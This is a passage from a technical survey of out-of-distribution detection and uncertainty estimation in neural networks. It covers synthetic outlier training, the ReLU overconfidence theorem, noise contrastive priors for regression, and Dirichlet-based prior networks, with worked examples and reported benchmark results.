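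The method uses training examples held back for calibration to set how far away the outliers should be. It scores how unusual each example is, using a squared distance that counts a step as larger in directions where the features vary little, and then places outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of these scores. If these percentiles are 9 and 16, an outlier in a direction where the features have a variance of 0.04 must lie between 0.6 and 0.8 units from the centre, since 0.6²/0.04 = 9 and 0.8²/0.04 = 16. In a direction with a variance of 4, the range is 6 to 8 units. This keeps the outliers from being trivially easy or impossible to tell from real features. Karzanov and Detyniecki report better results than earlier methods on near-OOD tests, where the unfamiliar inputs come from the same broad domain as the training classes, such as unseen breeds of animal.

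Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, place outliers between the classes. Late in training, the features of each class gather closely around a class centre, and the class centres all lie at about the same distance m from a common centre. The method averages the features of two images from different classes, with weights λ and 1 − λ, to make an outlier. For C classes, the distance d of such a mixture from the common centre follows

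d² = m² · [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1)]

With ten classes and equal weights, d is two thirds of m. A small extra network, used only during training, helps push these mixtures towards the common centre while the real features stay farther out.

On near-OOD tests, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10, 0.831 on CIFAR-100 and 0.842 on 200 ImageNet classes. Its AUPR on CIFAR-100, with familiar images as the positive class, was 84.9%, compared with 83.8% for both VOS and outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure did slightly better than BootOOD, with 94.6% against 93.8%. Features the network already has can therefore work about as well as a collected outlier set, but all of these methods still make many mistakes when the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones.

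The choice of detection scores also raises doubts about how BootOOD achieves its results. Wang and colleagues chose a different score for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the best score was the length of the feature vector, which is the quantity the method trains. On CIFAR-100 that score had an AUROC of 0.431, which is below chance, so they used the entropy of the class probabilities instead.

### Objects painted into street scenes

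Image generators can now add unusual objects to real photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) uses such images to train detectors that draw boxes around objects on the road. A detector normally learns to treat everything outside its known classes as background, so it may draw no box around an unfamiliar object, and an uncertainty score attached to the boxes then can't flag that object.

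The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and used a list of 90. The image generator Stable Diffusion painted these objects over existing ones or onto free stretches of road. A second model, which finds objects from text descriptions, checked the results because the generator sometimes failed to paint the requested object. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, for example, it might paint another car. The check restored the original picture in such cases, discarded empty regions and tightened the boxes around the remaining objects. The final training set contained 15,604 painted outliers in 10,702 images, and the detector learned them as one additional class.

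The best detectors trained this way beat the strongest earlier method on all three test sets of a benchmark of real street anomalies. Their average precision was 57.6, 29.4 and 39.2, against 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws more accurate boxes and raises fewer false alarms. On the test set of road obstacles, a version with a smaller network found 474 of 557 objects, while an ordinary detector found 142. A detector trained on the same street photographs with VOS, which teaches it how to score its boxes but not where to draw new ones, found only 16.

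Ilyas and colleagues also varied the number of outliers. In the table, known classes are ordinary objects such as cars and pedestrians, and all scores are average precision.

| Objects to find | No outlier images | 25% of them | 50% of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road obstacles | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Road anomalies | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| Lost objects | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
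| Known classes | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

A quarter of the outliers provided most of the benefit, with almost no loss of performance on the known classes. The team then tested whether the detector had memorised the objects on the list, 20 of which also appear in the test sets. Removing these 20 lowered the scores by at most 1.5 points, and removing 20 others lowered them by at most 0.5. With a different detector, one score fell by about four points in either case, which suggests that the drop came mostly from losing variety rather than from losing those particular objects.

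Label quality mattered more than the choice of objects. The check found 1,307 cars that the generator had replaced with other cars, which the detector would otherwise have learned to treat as outliers. Restoring the originals raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

### Why uncertainty does not spread outward by itself

All of these methods train the network on a limited set of outliers, so its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it extrapolates. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU classifiers, a very common type, become overconfident far from their training data.

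A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. When any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx moves outward along a straight line and, because there are finitely many regions, eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each raw class output changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the class with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit.

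For example, if there are two classes and the lead is 0.5α, the probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)), which is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the outer regions, and identical slopes almost never occur in a trained network. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all raw outputs by a constant, only makes the probability approach 1 at a larger α. With a constant of 10, the probability reaches 0.993 at α = 100 instead of α = 10.

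The result holds regardless of how the network was trained. Training on outliers near the data can make a ReLU classifier uncertain around them, but it will become confident again somewhere farther out. Some other architectures do not have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also proved that in a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, all classes approach equal probability far from the data.

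The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range, but it does describe what happens outside that range. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median factor required was 8.1.

### Training on the worst case near each outlier

Hein and colleagues tried to fix the problem within the valid pixel range by training on noise images. They made half of these by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform noise, then blurred both to produce smoother patterns. Noise images made up half of every training batch, and the loss penalised the highest class probability on them.

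During training, a second version replaced each noise image Z with a worst-case image u, chosen to make the network as confident as possible while keeping every pixel value within 0.3 of its value in Z. The search for u took 40 small steps, each in the direction that increased confidence. The table gives the average top probability of the CIFAR-10 networks, which can't be lower than 0.10 because there are ten classes.

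| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Training on noise made the network's predictions on similar noise completely uncertain, but changing the noise slightly restored 99% confidence. Only training on worst-case noise prevented this. Both training methods also made predictions uncertain on house numbers, which neither network had seen, but not on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble the training images. This is the clearest evidence of how far the effect reaches. It can cover large areas of the input space and still miss the unfamiliar inputs most similar to the training images.

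The theorem still applied far from the data. The median factor for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but remained at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for blind spots in ten strong detectors and found that the worst-case version tended to accept computer-generated faces with a particular expression as familiar.

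This kind of search can miss the true worst case, so certified methods calculate a bound instead. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between −0.2 and 0.4, or between 0 and 0.4 after a ReLU. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence for all images within a fixed distance of an outlier, and training can lower this limit. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the outliers for which the limit is calculated. The limit can also be much higher than the real maximum, because the calculation treats the units in each layer as if they varied independently.

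A different approach obtains a bound far from the data by changing the formula for the output. It fits explicit densities to the training data and to a broader background, and computes the probability of class k as

p(k | x) = r(x) · q(k | x) + (1 − r(x)) / K

where q is an ordinary classifier's output, K is the number of classes and r(x) is the probability that x comes from the training distribution and not from the background. This has the same form as the ideal output under outlier exposure, but here r comes from the fitted densities and not from whatever the network happened to learn. With the normal distributions from the earlier example, of variance 1 and 1.25, and ten classes, the top probability can be at most 0.18 at x = 5 and is practically 0.10 at x = 10, even if q is completely confident. Close to the training data r is high, so the bound does little for CIFAR-100 pictures shown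 to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Noise that detectors still miss

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, found that whether random static is an easy OOD input to detect depends on how many false alarms a user will tolerate. They used a version of AUROC limited to thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1%, where 0.5 is still random guessing and 1 is perfect. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the score for detecting Gaussian noise was 0.50 using the top class probability, 0.50 using a deep ensemble, and 0.53 using a dropout ensemble, in which each network also switches off random units during every prediction.

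The failure did not occur in every case. The dropout ensemble detected noise perfectly for networks trained on CIFAR-10, although the deep ensemble scored only 0.53. For a subset of ImageNet, the dropout ensemble scored 0.67.

Everett and colleagues then trained the ensemble on perturbed copies of its own training images. The perturbation changes every pixel by a small amount ε, in the direction that lowers the mutual information, which is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The training target is an increase in this estimate proportional to ε, so the proxy label reflects how far the input is from the data. At the largest ε, 0.02, the target is an increase of log K, the highest value the estimate can take.

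A digit image has 784 pixels, so these copies are at most 0.02 × √784 = 0.56 units from the originals. But the score for Gaussian noise, which is much farther away, still rose from 0.53 to 1.00, and the score for pictures of clothing rose from 0.62 to 0.92. In these cases, uncertainty learned very close to the data extended to inputs farther away. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers, however, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.68, so the direction of the effect depends on the datasets.

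Epistemic uncertainty estimates still vary widely in how well they detect OOD inputs. *probly* (November 2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using both OOD images similar to ImageNet and ones very different from it. The best methods expressed epistemic uncertainty either as a distribution over predictions or as a set of plausible predictions. Evidential models, which try to produce such a distribution with a single network, were among the worst.

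### When detection is learnable at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues concluded that, in general, no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution data alone. Suppose, for example, that the in-distribution inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a system later receives equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs. In one case, all the OOD inputs lie between 10 and 20, so the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 10. In another, they all lie between 5 and 6, where they outnumber the in-distribution inputs by ten to one, so the best detector rejects that range. The training data are identical in both cases, so any algorithm will produce the same detector, which cannot be the best in both.

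The two distributions overlap in the second world, but Fang and colleagues proved that learning can be impossible even without overlap, when the family of detectors is too limited to fit every region that the in-distribution inputs might occupy. Learning becomes possible under further conditions that restrict the possible distributions or require a sufficiently flexible family of detectors.

*ATOM* (2020) analyses one such restricted case, in which the in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and nearly all OOD inputs lie outside a ball around its centre, separated from the data by a margin γ. Under these assumptions, a good detector exists that also withstands small changes to the input. Learning it from in-distribution data alone takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d/γ². For a given margin, images with 3,072 pixel values therefore require about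 four times as many examples as images with 784.

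## Regression models trained to be uncertain on noisy inputs

A classifier can express complete uncertainty by giving every class the same probability, but a regression model has no equivalent because no probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range of numbers. Whoever trains it must decide how wide the prediction should become on a perturbed input, where it should be centred, and which of the model's outputs should represent the extra width.

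### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner and colleagues start from Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The prior, which is the weights' distribution before the network sees any data, is usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. But a single weight means little by itself, and many weight settings produce the same function, so nobody can tell from this prior how uncertain the network will be at x = 7, in the gap on the line.

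A noise contrastive prior states the belief about inputs and outputs directly. Its input prior says where the model should be uncertain: at x̃ = x + ε, where x is a training input and ε is normal noise with variance σ_x². For inputs that are categories, one can randomly switch some of them to other categories. Its output prior says what the model should predict there, which is a wide normal distribution N(y, σ_y²) around the original label y. The loss is

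L(θ) = −E_train[ln p_θ(y | x)] + γ · E_pert[D_KL(N(y, σ_y²) ‖ p_θ(· | x̃))]

Here p_θ is the model's predicted distribution, γ is the weight of the second term, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The output prior is centred on y because a prior centred on 0 would distort the predictions. Suppose a reading at x = 5.9 has the label 5, and noise moves its copy to 6.3. With a target centred on 0, the network's mean would have to drop from 5 to 0 within a distance of 0.4, and copies that land among the training data would pull the mean towards 0 there too. If the target is centred on 5 instead, the network learns to keep its mean near 5 and widen the range around it. Training on noisy inputs with their original labels is also a form of data augmentation, an old technique for improving generalization.

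### What each direction of the KL divergence punishes

For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the divergence is

D_KL(N(m₁, v₁) ‖ N(m₂, v₂)) = ½ [ln(v₂/v₁) + (v₁ + (m₁ − m₂)²)/v₂ − 1]

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL puts the target first, and reverse KL puts the model first. The table gives both in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, for a target of N(0, 1).

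| Model's output | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.01), too narrow | 47.2 | 1.8 |
| N(1, 0.01), too narrow and off-centre | 97.2 | 2.3 |
| N(0, 100), too wide | 1.8 | 47.2 |

Forward KL averages over values drawn from the target. Many of these lie near 1 or −1, where a model with a standard deviation of 0.1 has almost no density, so the penalty is large. Reverse KL averages over values drawn from the model, which all lie close to 0, where the target also has high density, so the penalty is smaller. Forward KL therefore penalizes overconfidence, while reverse KL penalizes excessive caution.

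Hafner and colleagues use the forward KL divergence, although their derivation from Bayesian inference leads to the reverse one. They saw no significant difference between the two in preliminary experiments and leave the question open. Both divergences reach zero at the same output, so the choice matters only when the network cannot match every target. Suppose half the copies at some point in the gap have the label 2 and half have 4, with σ_y² = 1. The best single normal distribution has a mean of 3 either way, but its variance is 2 under forward KL and 1 under reverse KL.

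### Which output carries the uncertainty

If the penalty applied to the whole prediction, the network could satisfy it by reporting more measurement noise in the gap. The Bayesian version avoids this by applying the penalty only to the distribution of the predicted mean. The network has one output for the mean and one for the noise variance, and only the last layer of weights leading to the mean is random. If h_i(x) are the numbers in the last hidden layer and s_i² are the variances of the corresponding weights, the epistemic variance is

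Var[μ(x)] = Σ s_i² · h_i(x)²

To make this variance small on the data and large elsewhere, the network needs hidden features that are near zero on training inputs and far from zero on perturbed ones. For example, if two weights have variances of 0.01 and 1, feature values of 1 and 0 give a variance of 0.01, while values of 1 and 2 give 4.01. The features of a ReLU-type network usually keep growing far from the data, so this variance grows too, whereas a ReLU classifier becomes more confident there.

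The penalty on the mean replaces the usual penalty on the weights. The replacement would be exact only if every weight setting gave a different function, so the loss is an approximation. This loss prevents weights from falling back to their prior one by one, a common failure in training Bayesian networks.

The other version has no random weights and adds an output π(x), the probability that x is out-of-distribution, with a target of 0 on training inputs and 1 on noisy copies. The final prediction mixes the network's normal distribution with the wide prior in the proportions 1 − π and π. For example, if both distributions have the same mean, the network's variance is 0.25, the prior's is 1, and π is 0.69, the mixture has a variance of 0.77. The best π is the density-ratio score u*(x), so it has all of that score's weaknesses.

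The Bayesian version has a similar weakness. Where readings are dense and evenly spread, ordinary inputs and noisy copies are equally common. Suppose the curve is flat there, the true noise variance is 0.25, σ_y² is 1 and both loss terms have equal weight. If a network's outputs could be set independently at each x, the loss would be lowest with an epistemic variance of 0.72 and a noise variance of 0.97. With plenty of data, the right values are nearly 0 and 0.25. The noise output rises because it has to cover the spread of the mean as well. Reducing γ to 0.1 gives 0.22 and 0.47, which are still too high. Neither result depends on the number of readings. Real networks cannot set their outputs independently at each x, so their values will differ.

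### Choosing which flights to label

Hafner and colleagues tested the method mainly through active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks which inputs to have labeled next. The probability of picking a candidate was proportional to (1 + Var[μ(x)]/σ²(x))², where Var[μ(x)] is the epistemic variance and σ²(x) is the predicted noise variance. A candidate with an epistemic variance of 3 scores 16 if its noise variance is 1, but only about 3 if its noise variance is 4. The version with the extra output used π(x) as its epistemic estimate. They compared the method with a Bayesian network with the usual weight prior and an ordinary network with a mean and a variance output.

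The small task was a gently rising sine curve whose noise increased with x. The models could acquire labels only within two bands and were tested on all points they had not seen. Each model started with 10 labels and added one every 1,000 passes over its data. Both models without the new prior overfitted early. Over five runs, the Bayesian network ended with a root mean squared error of 0.75 and an average negative log density of 10.3. The ordinary network ended with an error of 1.46 and a negative log density of about 130 million, because it gave tiny variances to badly wrong predictions. Both versions of the new prior did better, as long as the input noise was not too small.

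The larger task was to predict flight delays in minutes from eight variables. Each model started with 10 labelled flights and added batches of 10 from 700,000 candidates. The 100,000 test flights took place after the training flights. The two Bayesian networks fitted their labelled flights about equally well, but the one with the noise contrastive prior had the lowest test error of all four models. As the models without this prior overfitted, their negative log density kept getting worse.

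The team repeated the flight experiment with normal and uniform input noise, using variances from 0.1 to 1.0. The Bayesian version reduced the error at every variance and had the best negative log density at all variances below 0.6. For the version with the extra output, smaller noise improved the density but increased the error. This robustness to noise variance is reassuring for anyone who wants a better model from few labels. However, the sweep measured only performance on the test flights, so it does not show that the uncertainty values are independent of the noise variance.

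With all 700,000 labels, the prior did not improve the results. The negative log density was 4.38 with and without it, and the error was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without. The best earlier results were 4.89 and 26.57 minutes, which the networks beat even without the prior, so the improvement over published work came from the networks, not the prior. Hafner and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when the data are plentiful and similar to the test set.

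Active-learning results are weak evidence of how good an epistemic estimate is. Each model selected which flights to label, so the new prior may have helped it choose better flights or may have just reduced overfitting. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 active-learning strategies for one image classifier that differed only in the score used to choose images. With the Brier score as the loss, the active-learning results correlated at 0.98 with the average regret of the retrained models, but at only 0.47 with how well the epistemic estimate ranked inputs by regret. With the logarithmic loss, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.17.

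It is also unclear whether separating out epistemic uncertainty helps in choosing which inputs to label. In the classification experiments of *probly*, choosing by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty, possibly because ambiguous inputs near the boundary between two classes are useful to label. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) reports the opposite for regression. On each of five datasets, its models started with 1,024 labels and received 1,024 more, one at a time. Choosing by epistemic variance alone helped most when the noise was large, and much less on smooth functions with little noise. Flight delays are noisy, so the rule that divides by the noise variance is at least sensible there.

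### Pseudo-inputs in low-density regions

Many of the supposedly unfamiliar inputs made by adding Gaussian noise fall in the middle of the training data. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, had independently planned to use such noise but dropped it for this reason. They also object that noise contrastive priors harm the mean prediction. This can happen because each noisy copy keeps the label of the original input. In a simple calculation with evenly spread inputs and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a network fitted only to the noisy copies would flatten a sine wave of period 2 to 29% of its height.

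Their method first fits a mixture-of-Gaussians density to the training inputs. It then starts pseudo-inputs near the data and moves them up to five steps, each in the direction that lowers the density fastest. On the line, pseudo-inputs that start near x = 6 would move into the gap. Those that start where the density is flat, as around x = 3, would stay among the training inputs because no direction lowers the density.

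The network predicts a mean and a distribution over the precision, which is one divided by the variance. This distribution has two parameters, α(x) and β(x), and the predicted variance is

Var(y | x) = (β/α) · (α/(α − 1))

Segonne and colleagues write the variance as the product of β/α, the aleatoric part, and α/(α − 1), an epistemic factor that approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. If β/α is 0.33, the variance is 0.37 when α is 11 and 1.0 when α is 1.5. On pseudo-inputs, the loss pulls the distribution of the precision towards a fixed prior and needs no value for y. The mean is trained beforehand, so the pseudo-inputs cannot distort it.

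For real datasets, the team set the prior variance to the typical squared error of a model from an earlier training run. The model therefore learns to predict roughly its average error away from the data, which could be far too low where the function behaves differently than it does in the training data.

The placement of pseudo-inputs made a clear difference on one of two datasets. The researchers measured the average divergence between the precision estimates on OOD inputs and the prior. For white-wine ratings, it was 1.72 without pseudo-inputs, 0.94 with pseudo-inputs far from the data and 0.07 with pseudo-inputs near the edge of the data. For power-plant output, it fell from 0.66 without pseudo-inputs to about 0.02 with either placement. Agreement with the prior shows that the training target has spread to the OOD inputs, but it does not test whether the uncertainty matches the model's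 errors.

The density-based method beat Gaussian noise on eight of 12 standard datasets, judged by a lower bound on the data's log-likelihood. The downhill steps may not be the main reason, because leaving the pseudo-inputs at their starting points changed the score by less than 0.05 on nine of the datasets.

The direct comparison with noise contrastive priors is hard to trust. On the white-wine ratings, the published error is 0.77 standard deviations for a deep ensemble, 0.08 for a Bayesian network with a noise contrastive prior and 0.01 for one with the usual prior. Predicting tasters' ratings almost perfectly from a wine's chemistry is implausible, so the two Bayesian runs probably contain a mistake. Where the errors look plausible, the noise contrastive prior had mixed effects, raising the error from 0.29 to 0.40 on simulated robot-arm movements but lowering it from 0.16 to 0.09 on yacht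 resistance.

The method also depends on a good density estimate, which is hard to get for images. For image generators, Segonne and colleagues placed the pseudo-inputs among the short codes that the generator turns into pictures, because the density of these codes is readily available.

### Detecting missing data fast enough for control

A robot's controller may have to act a thousand times a second, which leaves little time to run an ensemble. Das, Umlauft and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Uncertainty Decomposition for Real-time Control*, add an output called EpiOut to a regression network. It gives a number from 0 to 1 in the same pass as the prediction, and its training set takes four steps to build:

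1. Train the mean and noise outputs on the N ordinary examples.
2. Draw several random points around each training input, for example three if the input is a single number. The variance of this noise is about one divided by the steepness of the trained model at that input.
3. Find the N random points closest to any training input, and replace each with that training input and the label 0.
4. Label all the remaining points 1.

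Placing three points around each of 200 readings gives 600 points. Removing the 200 closest to the readings leaves 400 examples of high uncertainty, and the readings themselves serve as 200 examples of low uncertainty. The removal reduces overlap with the training data, though where readings are dense, some of the 400 may still lie between them.

The variable noise partly addresses another weakness of density ratios. Where the model has a slope of 4, the noise has a variance of 0.25, so the uncertain examples lie close to the reading. Where the slope is 0.25, the variance is 4, and a wider area around the reading counts as familiar. The wider area is reasonable because a reading is more informative about nearby inputs where the curve changes slowly. But the slope comes from the fitted model, so if the model has smoothed over rapid oscillations, the slope there will be small and EpiOut will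 treat too wide an area as familiar.

Das and colleagues compared four models by a log loss relative to a trivial predictor, where lower is better. To turn EpiOut's output into a variance, they multiplied it by a constant fitted to the training data.

| Model | Curve with data in two bands | Surface with data in two clusters | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −3.69 | 873 | 0.15 |
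| Bayesian network | 0.73 | −75.6 | −1.37 |
| Dropout network | 2,603 | 2.34 | −1.65 |
| EpiOut | −0.08 | −76.7 | −1.74 |

EpiOut was best on two of the three tasks, but by small margins. For the robot arm, the team drew the training and test examples at random from the same recordings, so this result is weak evidence about missing data. The more relevant finding is that EpiOut was the only one of the four methods whose uncertainty was higher between the groups of training points.

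The team then simulated a quadcopter flying repeatedly around a square through unknown air currents. The controller stored each new measurement with a probability equal to EpiOut's output, so it collected many when it entered new areas and few on later rounds. Its vertical tracking error was 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 when measurements were taken at random, and it stored less data. The controller also corrected deviations more forcefully where the predicted noise was high. A detector of missing data is enough to decide whether a place needs another measurement, even if it doesn't estimate the size of the model's error.

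*ContraMap* (2026) applies a similar idea to maps of a robot's surroundings. It trains a classifier with an extra class for noise spread broadly over the input space, and uses the probability of this class as the uncertainty. The noise can feasibly cover the space evenly because a map has only two or three dimensions.

### Priors on whole functions

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also uses a prior on outputs, but one that specifies more than a wide range at each point. It trains a network to predict how a ship's position and motion change over time, and penalises departures from a Gaussian process, which favours smooth changes, at a fixed set of points. These points can be the centres of clusters of recorded ship states. With this choice, the prior acts where ships usually travel, whereas noise contrastive priors target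 the edge of the data and beyond.

*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains a network to imitate random functions drawn from a process that the researcher chooses. It then freezes this network and trains another to add corrections so that the predictions fit the real data. Different random functions give different predictions where data are missing, so their spread can serve as epistemic uncertainty without a proxy label for each input. The spread still depends on the chosen process, which determines how quickly the functions diverge away from the data.

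## Classifiers trained to output flat Dirichlet distributions on outliers

A classifier trained with outlier exposure gives the same flat prediction for an unfamiliar poker chip as for the ambiguous side of a one-euro coin. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) separates the two cases by having the network output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities.

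### A distribution over class probabilities

With three classes, a prediction consists of three probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃ that sum to 1. One can picture all possible predictions as the points of a triangle, with certainty about one class at each corner and equal odds in the centre. A Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over this triangle. It has one positive parameter α_k for each class, and its density at a point is proportional to

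π₁^(α₁−1) · π₂^(α₂−1) · π₃^(α₃−1)

The precision, α₀, is the sum of the parameters. The mean of π_k is m_k = α_k/α₀ and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(α₀ + 1), so a higher precision means less spread. The table compares three examples, with entropies in nats.

| Parameters | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation of π₁ | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
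| (100, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| (34, 34, 34) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.046 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.010 |

The entropies come from the formula that splits an ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, with random draws from the Dirichlet replacing the ensemble's members. The distribution (1, 1, 1) is flat, so every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. (100, 1, 1) is a confident prediction of class 1. With (34, 34, 34), nearly all draws lie close to the centre, which amounts to a confident prediction that the three classes are equally likely. This distribution and the flat one have the same total entropy, 1.10 nats, but the epistemic part is 27 times larger for the flat one. Most of the flat distribution's entropy, 0.83 nats, still counts as aleatoric, because a typical draw from it is itself an uncertain prediction.

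An ordinary classifier computes one raw output z_k per class. Setting α_k = exp(z_k) gives a Dirichlet whose mean is the usual class probabilities. But ordinary training determines only the ratios of the parameters. For example, (100, 1, 1) and (1, 0.01, 0.01) have the same mean and therefore the same loss, so the precision needs a separate training target.

### Sharp targets on the data, flat targets on outliers

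Malinin and Gales call a network with such a target a prior network. Its loss is

L(θ) = E_train[D_KL(Dir(t(y)) ‖ Dir(α(x)))] + γ · E_out[D_KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α(x)))]

where α(x) is the network's output, t(y) is a sharp target for an input with label y, and γ weights the outlier term. In 2018, Malinin and Gales chose the precision of t(y) by hand and put almost all of its mean on the labelled class. Their follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), sets the parameter of the labelled class to 1 + β and every other parameter to 1, with β equal to 100 or 1,000 depending on the dataset. The outliers can be generated images or another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

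Both targets are proxy labels. The flat target depends only on whether an input is in the outlier set, and the sharp target is equally sharp for every training input, regardless of how well the network has learned it. Malinin and Gales treat uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as a third kind, "distributional uncertainty". Under the definitions used here, it is epistemic, because training data from the unfamiliar region would reduce it.

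### How ambiguous inputs break the forward version

The loss above uses the forward KL divergence. Suppose a familiar input is equally likely to belong to any of three classes. Over many similar examples, the network receives the targets (100, 1, 1), (1, 100, 1) and (1, 1, 100) equally often. Forward KL penalises overconfidence, so the output has to cover all three targets, each in its own corner of the triangle. The best compromise is about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22), which concentrates its density in all three corners. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.66 nats, more than twice that of the flat target for outliers. The ideal network would therefore assign more epistemic uncertainty to a familiar, ambiguous input than to an outlier.

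With reverse KL, averaging the loss over the labels gives the same optimum as averaging the targets' parameters, because the log of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, apart from a normalising constant. The average of the three targets is (34, 34, 34), the distribution that represents known ambiguity. If 80% of the labels are class 1 and 20% are class 2, the optimum is (80.2, 20.8, 1), again with the right proportions and a high precision.

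Malinin and Gales tested both versions on three overlapping clusters of points, with outliers in a thin shell around them. With forward KL, the epistemic estimate was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. With reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside it.

The same fault can explain an odd result from 2018. Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits during both training and testing, and measured how well a forward-KL network distinguished them from characters of other alphabets. The AUROC was 0.998 with the differential entropy of the Dirichlet but only 0.223, far below chance, with the mutual information. Differential entropy is highest for the flat distribution, so a distribution with its density in the corners still scores lower than an outlier. Mutual information is higher for the corners, so the same distribution scores above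 an outlier.

### Results on images

The 2018 prior network detected OOD inputs much better than an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.985, compared with 0.908 for the classifier. It was no better at detecting its own mistakes on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.922 compared with 0.924. The area under the precision-recall curve for mistakes rose from 0.487 to 0.527, but the prior network also made slightly more mistakes, which by itself raises that score a little.

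The 2019 experiments compared both versions with an ensemble of five networks. Without an additional classification loss, forward KL raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 to 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 7.5% for reverse KL. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection using mutual information. Malinin and Gales report no forward-KL results for CIFAR-100.

| Training data | OOD test images | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
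|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.789 | – | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.856 | – | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | – | 0.578 |

In the last row, the prior network, trained with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, does little better than guessing and much worse than an ensemble trained without outliers. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the choice of outliers and the classifier's limited accuracy, not the loss. That is plausible, but it means the method depends on having training outliers similar to the inputs it will receive in use.

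They also trained prior networks on adversarial images, which are ordinary images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The target Dirichlet had a parameter of 2 for the correct class and 1 for every other, so it was very wide but still favoured the correct class. They then attacked the networks with full knowledge of the detector, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the answer and escaped detection. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the attacks had a success rate of 0.25, while attacks on the other defences reached 0.5, the maximum for this measure. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

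### Evidential deep learning drops the outliers

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, trains a Dirichlet output on the ordinary dataset alone. For an input with label y, the loss is

E_{π∼Dir(α)}[‖π − e_y‖²] + λ · D_KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

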